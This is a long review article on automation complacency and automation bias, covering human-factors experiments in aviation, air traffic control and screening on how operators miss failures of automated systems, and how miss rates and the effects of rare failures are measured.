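# Automation complacency and automation bias: why people fail to intervene, and how many needed interventions go unrecorded

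## Supervising automation and what counts as a needed intervention

Automation complacency and automation bias are two ways people fail to correct the automated systems they work with. A pilot shows complacency when he stops watching the autopilot and so doesn't notice the aircraft drifting off course. A doctor shows automation bias when she adopts a computer's wrong diagnosis without weighing the patient's symptoms. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, first examined these failures in aviation and later in medicine and other fields.

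People usually supervise automation because it cannot do everything. Designers automate what they know how to automate and, as Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation*, leave the rest to the operator. She identified two kinds of remaining task: monitoring the automatic system to see that it works correctly, and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it does not.

### Supervisory control and decision aids

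The amount of a task that automation leaves to the person varies a good deal. In 1997, Kaber and Endsley drew up a ten-level scale of automation, which Gawron reproduces in *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), a review of complacency research. The scale divides a task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and shows who does each at every level. At the level called decision support, the person and computer share the monitoring and the generating of options, the person alone selects, and the computer implements. Under supervisory control, the computer generates, selects and implements, and the person only shares the monitoring. At full automation, the computer does all the monitoring too.

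An autopilot is an example of supervisory control, since it flies the plane while the pilot watches. A decision aid warns, diagnoses or recommends but leaves the decision to a person, no matter who carries it out. Examples include collision warnings and software that marks suspicious spots on X-rays. Many workplaces have both. A pilot, for example, watches the autopilot and also listens for alarms.

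Under supervisory control, a person who does nothing lets the automation's action go ahead, so the typical mistake is failing to act. A decision aid's advice takes effect only if somebody follows it, so its user can go wrong either by acting or by failing to act. "Intervention" under supervisory control means stopping, correcting or taking over from the automation. With a decision aid, it means rejecting the advice or acting on a problem that the aid has not flagged. A warning system's silence counts as output here because its users take it to mean that nothing is wrong.

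### The four cases

On any one occasion the automation is right or wrong, and the operator intervenes or does not.

| | Operator intervenes | Operator does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Automation wrong, and the operator could have corrected it | Needed intervention, made | Missed intervention |
| Automation right | Needless intervention | Correct output accepted |

An intervention is needed when the automation is wrong and the operator has the information and time to correct it. A needed intervention is missed if the operator does not make it, or makes it too late to help. An intervention is needless if it overrides automation that was right. Errors that the operator could not have corrected fit none of these categories, however much damage they do.

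The miss rate follows from the top row:

miss rate = missed interventions ÷ needed interventions

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 40 of them wrong in ways the operator could have corrected. The operator overrides 30 of the 40 in time and also overrides 20 correct decisions. The operator has missed 10 of the 40 needed interventions, a miss rate of 25%. The intervention log, which records only the times the operator stepped in, has 50 entries.

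Suppose a second system makes 150 correctable errors in 1,000 decisions, and its operator also catches 30 of them and overrides 20 correct decisions. The log again holds 50 entries, in the same proportions, but this operator has missed 120 errors, a miss rate of 80%. The logs can't be used to tell the two operators apart because they cover only the left-hand column of the table. Estimating the rest of the table requires evidence from outside the log, such as planted failures, which are errors that an experimenter or auditor inserts to see whether the operator catches them.

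A low miss rate doesn't prove good supervision either. An operator who overrode all 1,000 of the first system's decisions would have a miss rate of zero but would intervene needlessly 960 times, and the plant would get no benefit from the automation.

### Omission, commission, complacency and bias

Researchers distinguish two errors that people make with automation, and drivers using satellite navigation can make both. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it. A driver who relies on the device to announce an exit makes this error by driving past when no announcement comes, although the road sign is in plain view. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice when contrary evidence is available. A driver makes this error by following the device past a no-entry sign into the oncoming traffic of a one-way street. If the sign were missing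 and the street otherwise looked normal, following the same advice would not be a commission error, because the driver would have no evidence against it.

Omission and commission errors happen on particular occasions, while complacency and bias describe how a person uses attention and evidence before and during those occasions. Automation complacency means checking the automation too little, and so noticing its failures late or not at all, though there is no agreement on how much checking is enough. Automation bias means using an automated cue instead of searching for information and weighing it oneself.

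Complacency and automation bias overlap. The driver who missed the exit had stopped watching the signs, which looks like complacency, and had relied on the device's silence instead of looking, which looks like bias. Researchers mostly studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey brought the experiments together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that the concepts describe different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, that attention is central to both, and that automation bias produces both omission and commission errors. The separate names remain useful because studies of complacency typically measure whether people notice that a system has failed, while studies of bias measure what people do with its advice.

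### Where the words came from

The term "complacency" entered this literature through the coding of aviation incidents. In April 1976 NASA began to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which let anyone in American aviation confidentially report an occurrence that seemed to threaten safety. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months, most of them from aircrew and about a third from air traffic controllers. In the scheme's first quarterly report, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) warned that increasing automation in the air and on the ground had created human-factors problems, and that people might not fully understand how much harm these could do. They planned studies of warning and alerting functions in particular.

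Researchers still use the definition of complacency that comes from this scheme. Gawron gives it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The word "unjustified" is difficult to apply because an analyst who reads a report after the event knows that the system's state was not satisfactory, and can easily conclude that the pilot was unjustified in assuming it was.

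In the title of a 1981 paper, the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener asked whether the term "complacency" was useful for air safety, and he called for experiments to give it some content. One account, which Aerossurance's *Complacency* traces to that paper, attributed complacency to experience, training and knowledge, all of which ought to prevent accidents. Complacency was supposed to make crews rush their checklists, monitor their instruments loosely and use poor judgement, but a cause that can produce all of those effects explains very little. Critics whose case appears in *Complacency*, an entry in SKYbrary's online reference work on aviation safety, still object to the concept. They call it a folk model, which replaces one broad term with another instead of breaking the thing down into smaller parts.

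One response was to treat complacency as a trait and measure it. In the early 1990s, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built a 20-item questionnaire on people's attitudes to everyday automation such as cash machines. Gawron describes a later test in which Prinzel and colleagues (2001) gave it to 40 undergraduates, who then monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. Those who scored above the median on complacency monitored worse. But complacency scores correlated at about 0.6 with a scale of proneness to boredom and at about 0.7 with a questionnaire on everyday lapses of attention, so the complacency questionnaire may measure general absent-mindedness as much as any specific attitude to machines.

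Bainbridge had meanwhile looked for the cause in the operator's job rather than the operator's character. The ironies she described, mostly with examples from process plants, concern what designers expect of people. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Manual control skills fade without use, so an operator who takes over in an emergency may be a beginner again just when the process is behaving unusually and requires more skill than average. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training. If she was right, much of what investigators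 had called complacency is how anyone would behave in that job.

Mosier and Skitka introduced "automation bias" in 1996. Drawing on research into heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to save effort, they proposed that people can use an automated cue as another shortcut instead of watchfully searching for information. The theory could then account for commission errors, such as when a pilot looks at automated advice, has contrary evidence on the panel, and follows the advice anyway. "Complacency" describes a pilot who was not looking, so it is a poor word for this kind of error.

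A year later, Parasuraman and Riley included both kinds of failure in a wider scheme. They used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. They added "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of overreliance and neglect. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

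Misuse leads to missed interventions, and disuse leads to needless ones. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. If a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on one in 100 of the healthy flights, crews will hear roughly ten false alarms for each true one. They are then unlikely to keep responding immediately to every alarm.

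### Hard cases

The definition of a needed intervention depends on the words "wrong", "could have" and "available", and real occasions strain all of them.

An override that comes too late to help counts as a missed intervention, even though the operator acted and the log records it. If it still reduced the damage, it counts as made, but late. It is harder to decide when the time available to intervene began. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller has had no such preparation and acts on minimal information, so the time available has to include the time it takes to understand the situation. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. If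 a failure gives no warning and leaves only a few seconds, the operator could not have intervened. For such failures, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response or, if the consequences of failure were unacceptable, not building the plant.

An operator may also be unable to tell that anything is wrong. Billings and colleagues describe an incident on May 16, 1976, when radar data processing failed for five minutes at the air traffic control centre in Miami. The indicator that should have shown that the display had frozen also failed, and the screens looked normal. The controllers missed nothing unless some other source could have revealed the fault in time. "Available" must mean what the operator could have obtained, not just what they looked at, because otherwise an operator who never looked would never be counted as missing anything.

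Lack of knowledge is harder to deal with than lack of information. Bainbridge argued that if a computer decides faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria, the person monitoring it cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules and so has "an impossible task". An error that only such a check could reveal does not count as a needed intervention. On a strict reading, neither does an error that a better-trained operator would have caught but this one could not. An employer could then lower the miss rate by training people less. The sensible remedy is to count the errors that the operator could not have caught separately and report that number alongside the miss rate.

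Operators sometimes notice an error and let it pass because they judge it harmless. A driver who sees that the navigation device has chosen a route two minutes longer than the best one, and stays on it to avoid the bother of changing, is neither complacent nor biased. Whether this is a missed intervention depends on how large a deviation counts as wrong, and someone has to set that tolerance before looking at what the operator did. If the operator knowingly lets through an error beyond the tolerance, that is a missed intervention, even if luck prevents any harm.

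The same difficulty arises when a person dismisses a warning. Billings and colleagues print in full the report of an airline pilot who was approaching San Francisco in July 1976 when the wing flaps failed to extend beyond their five-degree setting. To keep the approach stable, he deliberately increased the rate of descent, which set off the ground proximity warning, a very loud command to pull up that the crew could not silence. The standing instruction was to obey every such command, but he knew what had triggered it, carried on and landed safely. If the test is whether the device worked as designed, the warning was correct, since the aircraft was sinking fast, and rejecting it was a needless intervention. If the test is whether he should have pulled up, the warning may have been wrong and the rejection needed. The safe landing does not show that he was right to continue, and the pilot himself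 allowed that breaking off the approach might have been the best course.

An operator who accepts correct output without checking it has not missed an intervention, because none was needed. If a pharmacist approves 200 correct computer-generated doses unread and then does the same with the 201st, which is wrong, only the last approval is a miss. A period without errors therefore has no miss rate. To study complacency during such a period, researchers have to measure verification, which means checking output against independent information before accepting it. A signature or logbook entry is weak evidence of verification. Plants have long made operators keep logs to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Not every miss indicates complacency, because a pharmacist who reads all 201 doses carefully may still misjudge the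 wrong one.

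## Complacency: failing to notice that the automation has failed

Twelve years after Wiener called for experiments, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented the first experimental evidence that people who supervise automation while doing other work miss many of its failures. In later experiments, researchers have mostly tried to find out why this happens and whether it also happens when failures are as rare as they are outside the laboratory.

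### The three-task experiments

Forty people worked on a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the first of two experiments, participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on its target, switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised an automatic routine that monitored the engine gauges and corrected any reading that went out of range. Occasionally the routine failed to react, and the participant had to notice this and press a key. The gauges were in plain view, so the participant could have made the needed intervention each time.

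Parasuraman and colleagues varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of engine malfunctions it detected. For some participants it stayed the same, at either about 88% or little more than half. For others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. A large difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Participants detected 33% of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied.

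In the second experiment, participants only watched the gauges, and they caught nearly every failure whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So the failures weren't hard to see, and half an hour of watching was not too much for people who had nothing else to do. Participants missed many failures only when they also had other tasks. This suggests that people who find the automation steady shift their attention to their manual tasks, while people whose automation keeps changing continue to check it because they never settle on how far to trust it. The psychologist Neville Moray later argued that shifting attention in this way isn't necessarily a mistake.

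The routine's consistency seems to have mattered more than its accuracy. The 33% covers both constant conditions, including the one in which the routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions. People apparently got used to even that routine, though its poor performance should have kept them on guard.

The effect is large enough to change which automation is the better choice. In a later replication, the high level of reliability was 87.5% and the low level was 56.25%. Out of 100 malfunctions, a routine with a constant reliability of 87.5% leaves 12 or 13 for the person to catch, and someone who misses 67% of those lets about 8 through. A routine that alternates between the two levels leaves about 28, and someone who misses 18% of those lets about 5 through. The person and the alternating routine would together miss fewer malfunctions, though the person would have to make about 23 corrections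 instead of 4. This assumes that the pooled detection rate of 33% holds for the more reliable routine on its own.

### Where the attention goes

An earlier experiment on complacency found hardly any. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labeled with its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths. The students had to report when three Xs replaced an altitude, which was easy to see, and when two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which they could find only by comparing labels. For half the students, a computer aid announced aircraft at the same altitude. It missed two of the 24 cases in a session, one about 15 minutes in and the other near the end.

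The students with the aid detected 35 of the 40 conflicts that it missed, and the unaided students detected 36 of the same 40. The researchers had predicted that the aided students would come to depend on the aid and search less, especially at the end. The two groups gave similar ratings of their effort and attentiveness, and both became tired and bored.

Thackray and Touchstone thought their instructions might explain the result. They had told the aided students that the aid would miss a few cases and that backing it up was an important part of the job, and students tended to take these simulations seriously. The 1993 experiments suggest another explanation, that the students had no task besides watching the radar. The Xs also appeared in the altitude labels, so a student scanning for them was already looking at the numbers that revealed a conflict. The sample was also small. Every miss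 came in the last half hour, when 15 of 20 aided students and 16 of 20 unaided ones caught the conflict. Those numbers are compatible with the aid having no effect, but also with it raising the miss rate by 30 percentage points.

In the 1993 study, the automated gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks, so people might have missed failures simply because they were looking elsewhere. To test this, Singh (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, put the automated task in the centre. Six participants had automation with constant reliability and six had automation with variable reliability. Monitoring was again poor when reliability was constant, but not when it varied. In the same year, Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the tracking display so that participants could look at both at once. Participants still missed failures, which suggests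 that people can miss information they are looking at.

Among air traffic controllers, however, missing a conflict between aircraft was linked to looking less. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) simulated a future system in which pilots would share decisions with controllers, and gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts. When the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. When it was inaccurate, they detected one conflict better without it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review reports that, according to eye tracking, the controllers who missed that conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than without it.

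There is only weak evidence for the prediction that people who shift attention from the automation to their manual tasks will do those tasks better. Singh found no sign of such a trade-off, although six people per group are too few to rule one out. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023), people did simulated air traffic control with or without automation that detected and resolved conflicts. With the automation, participants reported less workload and less engagement, but they did no better on the tasks that remained manual.

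The questionnaire study by Prinzel and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Gawron reports that the students who scored high on complacency did worse at both manual tracking and monitoring. If they had simply been prioritizing tracking, they should have tracked better than the other students.

Some of the attention that leaves the automated task may therefore go to daydreaming instead of other work. That would still fit the 1993 result if other tasks give people a reason to look away and they then don't look back. Drifting off also isn't necessarily the same as tiring. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) treats disengagement from a supervisory task and loss of vigilance as separate states, each with its own pattern of eye movements.

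### When failures are rare

The automation in the 1993 experiments failed far more often than any automation a company would install. The engine in this kind of simulation develops 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, so even a routine that catches 87.5% of them fails 12 times an hour. A pilot may go years without seeing a particular failure. Laboratory miss rates could be too high for the field, because automation in the field deserves more trust. They could also be too low, because people in the laboratory are constantly reminded that the automation can fail.

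In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman reduced the failures to one per person. Participants did the three-task simulation, its monitoring task alone, or a simple vigilance task, and the failure came in either the first or the last ten minutes of a half-hour session. Participants doing all three tasks detected the automation's failure less well than they detected engine malfunctions when monitoring without automation. They were also less likely to catch the failure late in the session than early. Those who only monitored the engine did equally well early and late. Repeated failures are therefore not necessary for the effect, and competing tasks again made it worse.

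De Waard and colleagues (1999) tested responses to a single automation failure in a driving simulator. Twenty people rode in a car on an automated highway, where the system controlled the car's speed and kept it in a closely spaced line of traffic. In an emergency the system failed, and the driver had to take over speed control to avoid coming dangerously close to another vehicle. Only half of the participants took over. Studies like this give rough estimates because each participant faces only one failure and so contributes a single yes or no. Ten misses out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 30% to 70%.

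What people have been told about the automation can affect whether they notice a failure, even if they have never seen it fail. In the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, the automation missed one conflict. The instructions had led some participants to expect high reliability at that time and others to expect low reliability, and those who expected low reliability were better at detecting the failure. This makes it more plausible that Thackray and Touchstone's warnings kept their students alert. But trust also grew with time on the task before the failure, so hours of contrary experience may weaken the effect of a warning given at the start of a shift.

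#### The first failure

Many researchers expected the first failure to be the most dangerous. They reasoned that a person who has seen only correct output trusts the automation too much, and that the first error corrects this, making later errors easier to catch. They call this the first-failure effect.

The detection times in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment look like an example of complacency. The table gives the mean time that students with and without the aid took to notice the conflicts that the aid missed.

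| | First missed conflict | Second missed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Without the aid | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Aided students took twice as long as unaided students to notice the first failure, a statistically significant difference, but about as long to notice the second. The gap closed mostly because the unaided students slowed down over two hours. The aided students sped up by only about two seconds. The first failure may have made the aided students more careful and so offset their fatigue, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because everyone who met the late failure had already met the early one. Every student in both groups noticed the first failure within the 90 seconds allowed, so the aided students' slowness caused no misses there.

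Other results count against the idea that one failure is enough to restore vigilance. In the 1993 experiments, the automation failed repeatedly for participants in the constant-reliability condition, and they still missed most of the failures. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which people could choose whether to let automation handle one part of a task, which was sorting characters into letters and numbers. Students used the automation no less after it had failed, and in a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing. Parasuraman and Manzey judged the evidence for a first-failure effect to be mixed, and that still seems right. People are often slow or inattentive when automation first fails, but there is much less evidence that they reliably improve afterwards.

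#### What rarity does to a search

Researchers have measured the effect of rarity more precisely in visual search experiments without automation. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were equally hard to see in all three conditions. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the low-prevalence effect.

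Part of the explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. Another part is that they require more evidence before they report a target, which signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, predicts. Let *p* be the proportion of pictures with a target. An observer who wants to keep the average cost of errors as low as possible should report a target when the evidence is more likely with a target than without one by at least this factor:

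((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the factor is 1 when half of the pictures contain a target and 99 when one in a hundred does. An observer who applies the stricter standard will miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the factor at 1% is again 1. In airport security and cancer screening, a miss is far worse than a false alarm, so a rise in misses there is more worrying than one would conclude from the formula with both errors weighted equally.

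Some of the misses in these experiments may have been accidental responses. People who press "no target" hundreds of times get fast at it and sometimes press before they have finished thinking. Fleck and Mitroff showed in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when observers could correct their last answer. Two years later, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe used more complex pictures and found that observers failed to report many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

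The effect also appears among professionals at work. In a 2013 study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms from women known to have cancer into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cases. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half of the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

Automation makes targets rarer for the person who backs it up. Suppose one bag in 100 contains a prohibited item and software catches 95% of these items. The screener then has to find the remaining 5%, which are in one bag in 2,000. If the software improves to 99%, they are in one bag in 10,000. Each improvement leaves fewer items for the screener to find, but probably also makes the screener worse at finding them. The total number missed can still fall. If the screener's miss rate on the remaining items rose from 30% to 60%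 as the software went from 95% to 99%, the misses per million bags would fall from 150 to 60. But a safety case that multiplied the software's new error rate by the screener's old miss rate would predict 30, half the true number.

Nobody has measured miss rates for failures as rare as one in 10,000 or one in a million, and the figures from visual search can't be extrapolated that far. An airliner also has alarms and a second pilot, which laboratory participants lack. Still, the evidence fairly clearly suggests that a laboratory detection rate of 80% or 90% is less reassuring the rarer the failure is.

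Automation can also get gradually worse instead of failing outright. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid that started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Whether they reported a decline depended on how much the aid had degraded and how long they had been watching. Small declines are hard to detect partly because the number of errors varies by chance. An aid that falls from 90% to 85% reliability makes on average 15 errors in 100 decisions instead of 10, but chance alone often moves the count by three or more in either direction. Over 20 decisions, the average difference is only one error. Even an operator who checked every output would struggle to detect the change, so slowness in reporting a small decline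 is poor evidence of complacency.

### Professionals, practice and individual differences

Most of these participants were students or others without professional training, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. The controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study were fully qualified and experienced. In 2001 Galster and Parasuraman reported a similar result for general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments, who detected fewer engine malfunctions with an automated engine display and alerting system than without one.

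Simulator studies have also tested whether pilots notice "off-nominal" events, which are very rare and unexpected, such as another aircraft on the runway. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) used pooled results from such studies to test a computational model of when pilots notice these events. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) used similar evidence to estimate how likely pilots are to detect them. In the 35 studies these researchers assembled, pilots missed more events when they had no reason to expect them, when the events appeared away from where they were looking, and when they flew with a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a path to follow. Most of the events were not automation failures, so the studies don't measure complacency directly. They do show that trained pilots, like students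 at a simulator, miss rare events partly because they don't expect them and have something compelling to look at instead.

Reports from real flights also suggest that competing tasks matter. Gawron cites an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents that aircrew and controllers reported between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common error in situation awareness, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. Overreliance on automation, a separate category, was less common. However, reporters chose which incidents to send in and how to describe them, and a pilot may find it easier to admit being busy than trusting the autopilot too much. Even so, the reason crews gave most often is also the leading explanation from the laboratory.

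Some researchers doubt that laboratory results carry over to complex workplaces. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found that as automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves but people cope worse when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning objected in 2020 that they had not found this trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. These operators know the plant well and work in crews, and the automation is one part of a large job. But a study with few professional crews can easily miss a real effect. The disagreement is about how large the problem is in a given workplace, which results from students cannot settle.

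Practice with a simulation may even add to the problem, because it also gives people more experience of automation that works. In the 1993 experiments, people who worked with the same system for a total of two hours monitored it poorly, and Singh found the same result in sessions spread over two days.

Researchers have had limited success in predicting who will do badly. Newer studies measure people's state during the task instead of their general attitudes, but the results have been unstable. Griffiths and colleagues studied how quickly people resolved conflicts by hand after automation had been resolving conflicts for them. When a participant's trust rose above its usual level, their next response was slower. Among people who were trusting to begin with, it was slower by nearly ten seconds for each point on the trust scale. Oddly, greater fatigue went with faster responses in people who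 were generally not tired.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) repeated the work and found neither effect. Instead, people who were more engaged in the task took over faster, and people with a higher workload took over less accurately. The engagement result is consistent with the idea that complacency comes from drifting attention, but it too comes from a single study and needs to be replicated.

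## Automation bias in pilots and laboratory crews

Drifting attention explains omission errors more easily than commission errors. Mosier and Skitka spent much of the 1990s studying how often students and airline pilots make each kind of error, and why.

### Three proposed causes

One proposed cause of automation bias is that people want to save mental effort. Comparing a warning with several gauges takes more time and thought than obeying it, and if the automation is good, the result is usually the same. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka said in an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

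People may also believe the computer is more capable than they are, and defer to it as they would to an expert even when their own evidence contradicts it. Aviation Today suggests a variant in which pilots defer mainly because they doubt themselves. A pilot who has not been following events closely may find it easier to believe that he missed something than that the computer is wrong.

The remaining proposal is that people share out responsibility. People tend to try less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research, Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. If operators treat a computer as another member of the team, they may leave part of the watching to it.

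These causes would call for different remedies. If people are saving effort, putting the contrary evidence where they can't avoid seeing it should help. That would do little for people who see the evidence and still defer to the computer. People who have handed over responsibility might improve only if someone made them answer for the result. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" hides such differences. Organisations that use the term tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

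### Students with and without an aid

Researchers can blame automation for an error only if they know how often people would make it without the automation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared errors with and without automation among 80 undergraduates, who flew eight short simulated flights on a personal computer. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map and when any of several gauges entered a red zone. A gauge stayed in the red zone for ten seconds unless they responded.

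Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The other half had only the map and gauges. The researchers warned the aided students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the other instruments were always right.

The aid was silent on six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. When it was silent, the aided students missed 41% of the events, while the unaided students missed 3% of the same events. When it gave a wrong instruction, the aided students followed it 65% of the time. Of the 39 aided students in the analysis, only one never followed a wrong instruction, and nine followed all six.

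The paper's abstract reports that unaided participants outperformed aided ones, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. Over the whole session, however, the aided students did better, according to totals in Skitka's NASA report. The table breaks down the average number of correct responses.

| | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
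| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 follows from the totals and is unsurprising, since students who never received the wrong instructions could not be misled by them. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the routine events and about six fewer on the others. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped providing a net benefit once it failed on roughly one event in five, instead of about one in eight. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but in a cockpit the few errors an aid causes might be much worse than the many it prevents.

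The 3% figure probably overstates how capable the unaided students were. They got about 18% of the routine events wrong, and there is no obvious reason why the six critical events would be so much easier. The scoring may explain the difference. A routine event required the correct response, but on a critical event the researchers counted any response, even the wrong button, as a sign that the student had noticed. They applied this lenient rule to both groups, so the gap between 3% and 41% is still good evidence that the aid made people notice less.

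The 65% has no such comparison. An experimenter could make one by having a human partner call out the same wrong instruction, then comparing how often people obeyed the partner and the computer. Skitka argued that no comparison was possible, because nobody can follow an aid's wrong instruction without an aid. Without one, the experiment shows that students often follow false prompts, but not whether it matters that a machine produces them. Skitka also noticed that the aid's wrong instructions told students to do something when the gauges generally implied that they should do nothing, or something else. Some students may have followed the instructions because they preferred acting to waiting.

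A second experiment in the same NASA report suggests that the error rates were not due to chance. This time all 144 students had the aid or worked with a partner who did. On average they made omission errors on 31% of the opportunities and commission errors on 54%, and working in pairs did not help.

### What the students' answers suggest about causes

After the first experiment, the aided students filled in a questionnaire, and their answers did not fit any of the three causes neatly. They estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave, when it was actually right about 94% of the time in both. So an exaggerated belief in the computer's accuracy cannot explain the average student's errors.

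Students with the aid also reported the same difficulty and effort as unaided students, and they did not do significantly better with the joystick. If the aid saved them effort, they didn't notice it or put the saved effort into the manual task. But the effort questions covered only whether students had tried to improve and to respond faster, and someone can try hard to do that while seldom checking a gauge.

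Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But off-loading responsibility to an aid is nearly the same as relying on it, and a student who had stopped watching the gauges could truthfully agree with the statement whatever her reason for stopping. Believing that the aid improved one's accuracy had similar correlations with error, and that belief was correct for most of the session.

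The signs in Skitka's table imply that students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, although she describes the result as if those who thought it most reliable had erred least. Distrust may have protected students, but it is equally possible that those who checked the gauges often caught more of the aid's mistakes and so came to trust it less.

Skitka's group then tested the idea of superior ability more directly. Seventy students read a scenario in which they were flying a twin-engine aircraft, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose an engine 18 times. The reliability figures for the computer and the gauges changed each time, and an airport was either nearby or far away.

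When the two sources were equally reliable, the students did not lean towards the computer to any significant extent, as they would if people deferred to computers as such. Most chose whichever source had the higher stated reliability, and the distance to the airport made no difference. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. In a similar scenario about a car with a possible oil problem, 69 other students averaged −0.01.

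Individual students differed more than the average suggests. In the aircraft scenario, scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so a typical student favoured one source in 12 of 18 choices, and about as many students leaned towards the gauges as towards the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came mostly from not consulting the gauges, because people who had the contrary evidence in front of them used it sensibly. This is limited evidence against a general deference to machines, because the students had no other task and no time pressure, and had been told how reliable each source was, which operators seldom know.

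### Airline pilots

Professional pilots have more reason than students to avoid shutting down the wrong engine. The best-known result on pilots making this error comes from *Electronic checklists*, in which Degani and Palmer (1991) had twelve crews from a major airline fly a series of short trips in a NASA simulator. Some crews had a paper checklist, others had an electronic one on which they touched each item to confirm it, and the rest had an electronic one that sensed completed items and ticked them off automatically.

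On the last flight, birds struck the aircraft just after takeoff, and a fire warning came on for nine seconds. Both engines had lost power, but the right one was in much worse condition, so shutting down the left engine meant giving up the better one. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, examined how the crews decided what to do. Later writers usually quote the finding that 75% of crews with the automatic checklist shut down the left engine, against 25% of those with the paper one.

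Those percentages represent three of the four crews with the automatic checklist and one of the four with the paper checklist. One of the three restarted the engine immediately. Two of the four crews that confirmed items by touch shut the engine down, so shutdowns increased with the level of automation. But if the checklist made no difference and four of the eight crews with paper or automatic checklists were going to shut down the engine anyway, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about half the time.

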